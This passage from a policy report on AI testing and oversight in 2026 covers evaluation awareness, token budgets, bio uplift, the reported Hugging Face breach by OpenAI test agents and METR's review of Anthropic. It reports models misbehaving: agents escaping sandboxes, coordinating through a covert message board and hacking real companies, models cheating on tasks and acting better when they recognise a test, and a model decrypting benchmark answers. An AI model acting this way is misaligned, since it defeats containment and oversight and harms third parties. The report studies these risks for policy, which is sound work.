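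In one honeypot, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when one of the testing patterns was suppressed. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. If so, testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test.

The result has other possible explanations. Suppressing a pattern may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the pattern may have represented ethical caution as well as recognition of tests. The effect also varied by scenario, with suppression leading to one or a few bad actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and none in scenarios about financial crime. Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them.

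These numbers fit Anthropic's conclusion that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of the improvement over earlier models. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone. Its researchers suspected that signs of a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent. Even with that fairly innocent cause, the tests would still understate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

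### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

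Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that evaluation awareness had risen in Chinese models too, from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Anthropic now checks a model's internals, as well as its words, for signs that it recognizes a test. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed the automated auditor's transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of those transcripts, the internal signs of recognition were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

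cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair. The suppression experiment had given at least a rough estimate for Sonnet 4.5, and without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the newer model's results.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 on general sale, a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a few days on a single task and called the results very tentative.

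Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Stating that the model was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

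These findings may be compatible. The line peralice added mentioned a benchmark and what it measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the purpose of the test. If so, awareness does not always bias results in the same direction, so testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap directly.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would make it look more capable than it was. A model could also hide dangerous capabilities by deliberately underperforming.

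Models may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, though models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned this recognition in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this was no longer visible in newer models, and that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

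### How the computing budget changes the result

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much computing power, one part of elicitation, can change the result of a capability evaluation. The British institute measured hacking ability as a time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. It limited the number of tokens (words and parts of words) that a model could read and write in each attempt. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

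About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only in attempts that used at least 10 million tokens. No model finished the institute's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. A tester who keeps the same modest budget each year will therefore underestimate both the latest model's abilities and the speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the institute's estimate of the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

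The institute got these gains with three simple methods, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave models more tokens, replaced the early parts of long attempts with summaries so that models could keep working, and let models submit answers repeatedly. In the hacking tests, the software signalled when the model had succeeded. That feedback would be unrealistically helpful in many fields, but probably not in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit works.

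Larger token budgets helped much less in some other areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allows large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, a much larger budget made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It may therefore help less with biology than with hacking, because a model can't check a laboratory protocol unless someone does the experiment.

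These results are evidence against short testing windows. The institute's main set of hacking tests in this research had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each. At 50 million tokens per attempt, testing one model could use almost 18 billion tokens, 20 times as many as with the smaller budget. With enough computers, testers can run the attempts at the same time, but the steps within a long attempt have to happen in order. Testers also need time to find out why a model failed, repair a broken tool and try again. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, the month of its release, and described its work as a "preliminary exploration". A full 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 would be an improvement.

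A tester who used the small budget could honestly report a limit of 2-hour tasks for a model that can do 14-hour tasks. If the threshold for stronger precautions lay between those two figures, the model would pass. Models also tend to get cheaper to use, so an attack that is too expensive at release may be affordable a year later, when nobody is testing that model any more. AISI had not found the upper limit even with far larger budgets. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks, and it expected better results with even more.

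### What a run of clean tests can rule out

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

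After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses similar to the tests would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need 3 million tests without a failure.

Few dangerous behaviours are tested nearly that many times. Anthropic ran about 26,000 prompts on Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning on, in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a user for a crime. Anthropic found no deceptive actions. If the prompts had been independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.012%, or roughly 1,150 failures in 10 million similar situations. The real bound is weaker because the prompts came from a set of hand-built scenarios and many were probably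 close variations of one another.

The Anthropic system card gives an example of a failure that tests would almost certainly miss. A model might insert a security backdoor, a hidden way into a program, about once in every million coding requests. With 3,000 tests, the chance of seeing this even once is about 0.3%. Over 10 million requests, the model would produce about ten backdoors.

Anthropic also tested whether models could deliberately misbehave this rarely. It told each model how many times the model would be run and that testers would examine 10% of the runs, then asked it to produce a forbidden word at least once without testers seeing the word. No model did this reliably when there were more than 1,000 runs, so a deliberate strategy of this kind seemed unlikely in 2025. But failures can also be rare without being deliberate, if the circumstances that trigger them are unusual.

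This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots show how it can mislead when they don't. The model misbehaved in 0 of 100 honeypot tests, which gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate of misbehaviour. When researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of the same scenarios. The 3% bound was calculated correctly, but for a model that often recognised the test. It would not apply to real use if the model were in a different state there. Running more of the same tests would lower the bound without correcting for that difference.

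The bound is also the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for failures instead of encountering them by chance, and they can share what they find. A safeguard that holds in 99.9% of random attempts is of little use against them if the remaining 0.1% includes a method that anyone can copy.

Unexpected behaviour that a test was not designed to measure can be more informative than another good score. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during hacking evaluations.

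### From biological knowledge to an attack

A test of biological knowledge measures whether a model can answer questions. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials, whether they can do the laboratory work, and whether the police find them first. CAISI tests models with some safeguards switched off, which measures their knowledge better but does not measure these other conditions.

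A knowledge test could give the same score to two models that improve an attacker's chances by very different amounts. Suppose that an attack has four steps and that a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all four is 0.01%. A model that raises only the chance of completing the planning step, to 90%, increases the overall chance ninefold, but only to 0.09%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 50% increases the overall chance to more than 6%.

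Uplift studies in real laboratories cover more of these steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes its trial as the largest and longest randomised test of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. The trial mainly measured whether participants completed a series of tasks that stood in for reverse genetics, in which researchers produce a virus from its genetic material. Access to the models did not improve completion, but participants with access needed less time and fewer attempts to succeed at one of the tasks, growing cells.

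The study found no benefit on the main outcome, but this is fairly weak evidence because few people in either group completed the tasks, and the models date from mid-2025. The study also suggests why knowledge tests can mislead. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People may learn to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye better from a demonstration than from text.

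Novices benefited much more from models when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gain varied a lot between tests. On part of one coding test, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but on long written questions about virology, novices with models did no better than those without.

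More recent evidence shows the same gap between useful help and a workable plan. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in an exercise with a 16-hour limit, in which some participants worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have reached it.

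None of this shows that the biological risk is small. UK AISI's own laboratory studies of novices gave more worrying results, and an attacker may have more training than a novice or work in a group. The model may also encourage attempts by people who would otherwise have given up, which a laboratory trial can't measure because it recruits its participants. A knowledge test is most useful as an early warning, for identifying which models need slower and more expensive studies.

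### What testers would need

Most obviously, testers need access to the model's internals. Only researchers who could change the internal numbers of Sonnet 4.5 could run the suppression experiment. A tester who uses a model through the customer interface can count how often it mentions a test, but cannot measure how often it recognises one without saying so. Testers cannot always see even the model's written reasoning. Anthropic generally had no access to the reasoning of other companies' models, so it could not tell how far evaluation awareness had affected its comparison of those models with Sonnet 4.5. However, giving outside organisations copies of a model's weights creates more places from which someone could steal them.

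Testers also need to know how the developer trained the model. The 100 honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. An outsider who did not know this might have taken the model's perfect score as evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Testers also benefit from access to earlier snapshots of the model. Anthropic saw signs that the model recognized tests grow stronger during training, and an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final model when researchers suppressed those signs.

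Testers could check whether their tests resemble real use by comparing them with records of it. OpenAI found the gap between its evaluations and production only because it had data on both. Before release, the closest substitute is records of the developer's internal use. Anthropic ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the actions that Sonnet 4.5 took while helping its staff write software, and found no increase in concerning behaviour over earlier models. Outside testers would need access to those logs, or at least the power to choose which samples to examine.

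Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. He argued that an audit team needs expertise to match each role in the development team. This would be hard for a unit as small as CAISI, which would have to compete with the companies for specialists in training, security and biology.

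Time and computing power are easier to specify. A testing agreement or a law could require testers to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, rather than set a fixed number of days. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets" and to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. If it succeeds, testers could say in advance how much computing power they need, and it would be clear when a developer was limiting the test by offering less. Without such a standard, a government can truthfully say it has tested a model even if it spent only a week on tests that could not have found the danger.

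Some testers also need security clearances to assess biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks, because they may have to compare a model's answers with classified information. This gives government institutes an advantage over private assessors. But the experts who can recognise a dangerous answer often don't know how to get the best performance out of a language model, so they have to work with people who do, in a secure facility with enough computing power to run the model.

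## The Hugging Face breach: harm during testing, before release

Government testers usually start work when a model is nearly ready for release, after the developer has spent months training it and testing it in-house. In July 2026, during OpenAI's in-house tests of how well several models could hack, some of them got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a check tied to public release would not have applied to it.

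### From a training run to another company's servers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training runs in May. Copies of the models were working as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had meant to keep many of these agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in a piece of shared software, and on 26 May an agent got onto the internet. Agents working on separate tasks came to use the shared software as a message board to exchange what they had found. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

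On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared software and it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents looked for answers on other companies' computers. On 9 July they got into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. That intrusion ended on 13 July.

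Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

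The damage was far below any threshold for extreme risk, but OpenAI's containment did little to limit it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent had only simulated its destructive commands to the company's cloud systems. A less cautious model with the same access could have done much more harm.

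### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that its AI-based monitoring had detected an attack by an autonomous agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, including Anthropic's, but safeguards blocked much of the work because the evidence looked like an attack. They used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

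OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, then notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July. It is unclear when federal officials learned of OpenAI's role. The first announcement, OpenAI (2026), described the main model only as a "pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that the model was for internal use only. A full technical report followed on 26 August, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

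OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took almost eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to reach that understanding. Its staff had seen warning signs, but these did not reach people who understood them and could stop the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, so the estimate is probably too optimistic.

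### Other incidents in 2026

The breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among those that gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

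Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to weak control over outside testing partners. Those partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 that July showed that a government laboratory can have the same problem.

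In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. Another incident involved a false tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September.

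### What the rules covered in July

No US advisory scheme in force in July is known to have given officials a say in how securely developers ran their own tests. No public evidence shows that CAISI's agreements require developers to submit research prototypes. The reviews planned under Executive Order 14409 were tied to a model's release, and the White House had not yet finished the framework for them.

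GPT-5.6 shows how narrow these checks were. CAISI had tested the model, and by 7 July officials were reportedly satisfied that OpenAI could release it. Within a week, copies of the same model with reduced safeguards were taking part in the breach. The government's review may have been sound for customers' use, but OpenAI was using the model under different conditions.

The Seoul commitments came closer because they applied to development as well as deployment, but they did not require anyone outside the company to inspect a test environment.

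US disclosure rules were also patchy. Axios reported in September that Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents and that state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. California and the EU both have reporting rules for developers, but neither has a general requirement that they tell every victim promptly.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House within days of OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. If the Homeland Security Department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a developer to cut off users, suspend accounts or shut a model down. Disobeying an order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day. The developer could appeal, but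 asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order.

The bill would generally apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Ted Lieu's House website, lists several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. It also reports the Trump administration's argument that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

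It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Covered incidents include a model evading its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout. The department could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and the bill does not settle the question. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain why the bill treats testing as a safe place for dangerous behaviour.

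The reporting deadline would not have made much difference either. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI went public within two days of its alert on 19 July. A duty to report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one, would have been more useful. OpenAI's internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, so a report could have reached the government more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

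Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to the NSA for testing before public release. In an article on Ted Lieu's House website, Warner cites the breach as support for the proposal. But OpenAI had no plan to release its research prototype, so a requirement triggered by release would not have applied to it. Another Warner Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is more relevant because it aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

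On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year (Ted Lieu's House website, 2026). Neither that bill nor Warner's proposals appear to have become law.

### The task force's demand for reports

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced days earlier, issued a statement. It told all developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

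The demand was a public instruction, but its legal force is unclear. The statement set no penalties, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how officials would enforce it. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with developers, which Trump has called "morally binding". The word "immediately" also doesn't make clear whether a company must report a suspicion or may investigate first.

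The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, would build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. Officials had therefore demanded reports before they had a system to receive them. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

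State officials already had the power to investigate. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Such investigations may make developers more careful, but they start after the harm has happened.

OpenAI itself made the most immediate changes. It paused some training and required monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules are sensible, but OpenAI can change them.

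### What earlier checks would require

The simplest earlier check would be a security standard for test environments. It could require developers to separate tests from the internet and from their other systems, monitor the tests continuously, and name someone with authority to stop them. Inspectors could try to break out of the environment before a developer put a new model in it. The standard would also need to cover outside testing partners and government laboratories, since both had containment failures in 2026.

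Anthropic wrote in a statement quoted by PBS that a model is tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That uncertainty is a good reason to design the test environment for a more capable model than the developer expects. A standard based only on the previous model's scores could already be out of date when testing begins.

Developers could also give notice before risky tests, especially hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Requiring notice for every run would be unworkable, because one company can have more than 140,000 runs to review. A government could instead ask for notice when a developer starts a new series of tests or moves to a substantially more capable model. That rule would not have covered the first escape at OpenAI, which happened during training, so it would have to include some training runs as well.

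Officials also need to know which internal models exist. A research prototype has no launch date, so reviews would have to begin when a model reaches a certain level of capability or enters internal use, as in the SAFE bill. Officials would need internal records and conversations with staff as much as access to the model, because the most useful evidence at OpenAI in June was a set of warnings that different teams had not connected.

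Developers have reason to worry that controls will slow their work. OpenAI wrote that its new controls had required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Tighter controls can also make tests less informative. The models had access to the shared software because some tasks required them to install programs, and they used it to reach the internet. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold, but a test run that way may not show the most a model can do. Monitoring avoids much of this conflict because people can watch for an escape without limiting the model's abilities.

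The need for secrecy is harder to address. A list of internal models could reveal a company's research plans, and outside access adds to the risk of theft. Early publication can also help attackers if it describes unfixed software flaws, and OpenAI had to warn the maker of the shared software about several. Confidential reports to the government would meet some of these concerns, and the Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws. But Hugging Face would not have learned from a confidential report to Washington that it needed to replace its stolen credentials. A reporting rule would need a separate duty to warn victims, even when the technical details have to wait.

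## METR at Anthropic and the White House accord: outside assessors chosen by the developer

Anyone reviewing a developer's internal models needs to see the models and the developer's records and to talk to its staff. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic gave much of this access to METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR is an outside assessor, a non-governmental body that examines a developer's models or safety claims. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a risk that tests tied to a model's release mostly miss.

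### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

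Anthropic also gave METR the scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most of its staff. These dates matter because someone who sees only the launches will measure progress late and may miss a model that the company never launches.

METR called the access unprecedented, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It analysed Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own, so a mistake in the company's records could have carried over into the findings.

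### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

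The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

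The baseline is also uncertain. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The unreleased models are some evidence against a temporary jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit one large step at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the newer internal models make this explanation hard to maintain.

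### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Factors other than AI could explain a faster pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

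Interviews suggest that AI may be helping by making experiments quicker to code. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff voting by emoji estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

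A twelvefold gain for researchers can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in a post on her blog, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. Write c for the earlier growth rate of training compute and m for the earlier rate of improvement in methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, then the new rate of improvement in methods, m′, satisfies:

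c + m′ = 2(c + m), so m′/m = 2 + c/m

If training compute had been growing at 50% to 100% of the rate at which methods improved, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour, unless experimental compute also grew faster. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

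Her result is close to the staff's 12, but both numbers are uncertain. If the labour exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour rather than 6.25 times. The two figures are compatible, but the calculation does little to confirm either.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that might lead to this ability. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

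Acceleration also makes outside assessment harder. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the 11-week assessment as it used to make in about 22 weeks. At that rate, it would make two years' worth of progress by its earlier pace between annual audits.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's agreement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

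Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a detailed account of what made one company faster could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company alone decided what to remove. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites.

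METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

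### What the August report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a true factor above two plausible.

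METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was literally true, but "roughly two" would have told readers much more, especially since two was Anthropic's own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

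METR had found problems in an earlier report too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied in part on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public reports of such automation supported it. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published separate reviews of the original and the planned revision.

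These reviews are the best argument for letting outsiders see private documents. Someone who read only the public August report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two. But METR took about three months to correct the impression the report gave, and by then Anthropic was using newer models.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways of meeting the threshold for AI-accelerated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it had sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

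The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. Including expected doublings is sensible because benchmark results reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waited for the scores to show a doubling would take precautions late.

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on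 what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, the system card for Mythos 5.2 said the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But anyone who relied on the system card would have missed the more important one. The clearest disclosure came in a share prospectus, perhaps because US law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements there.

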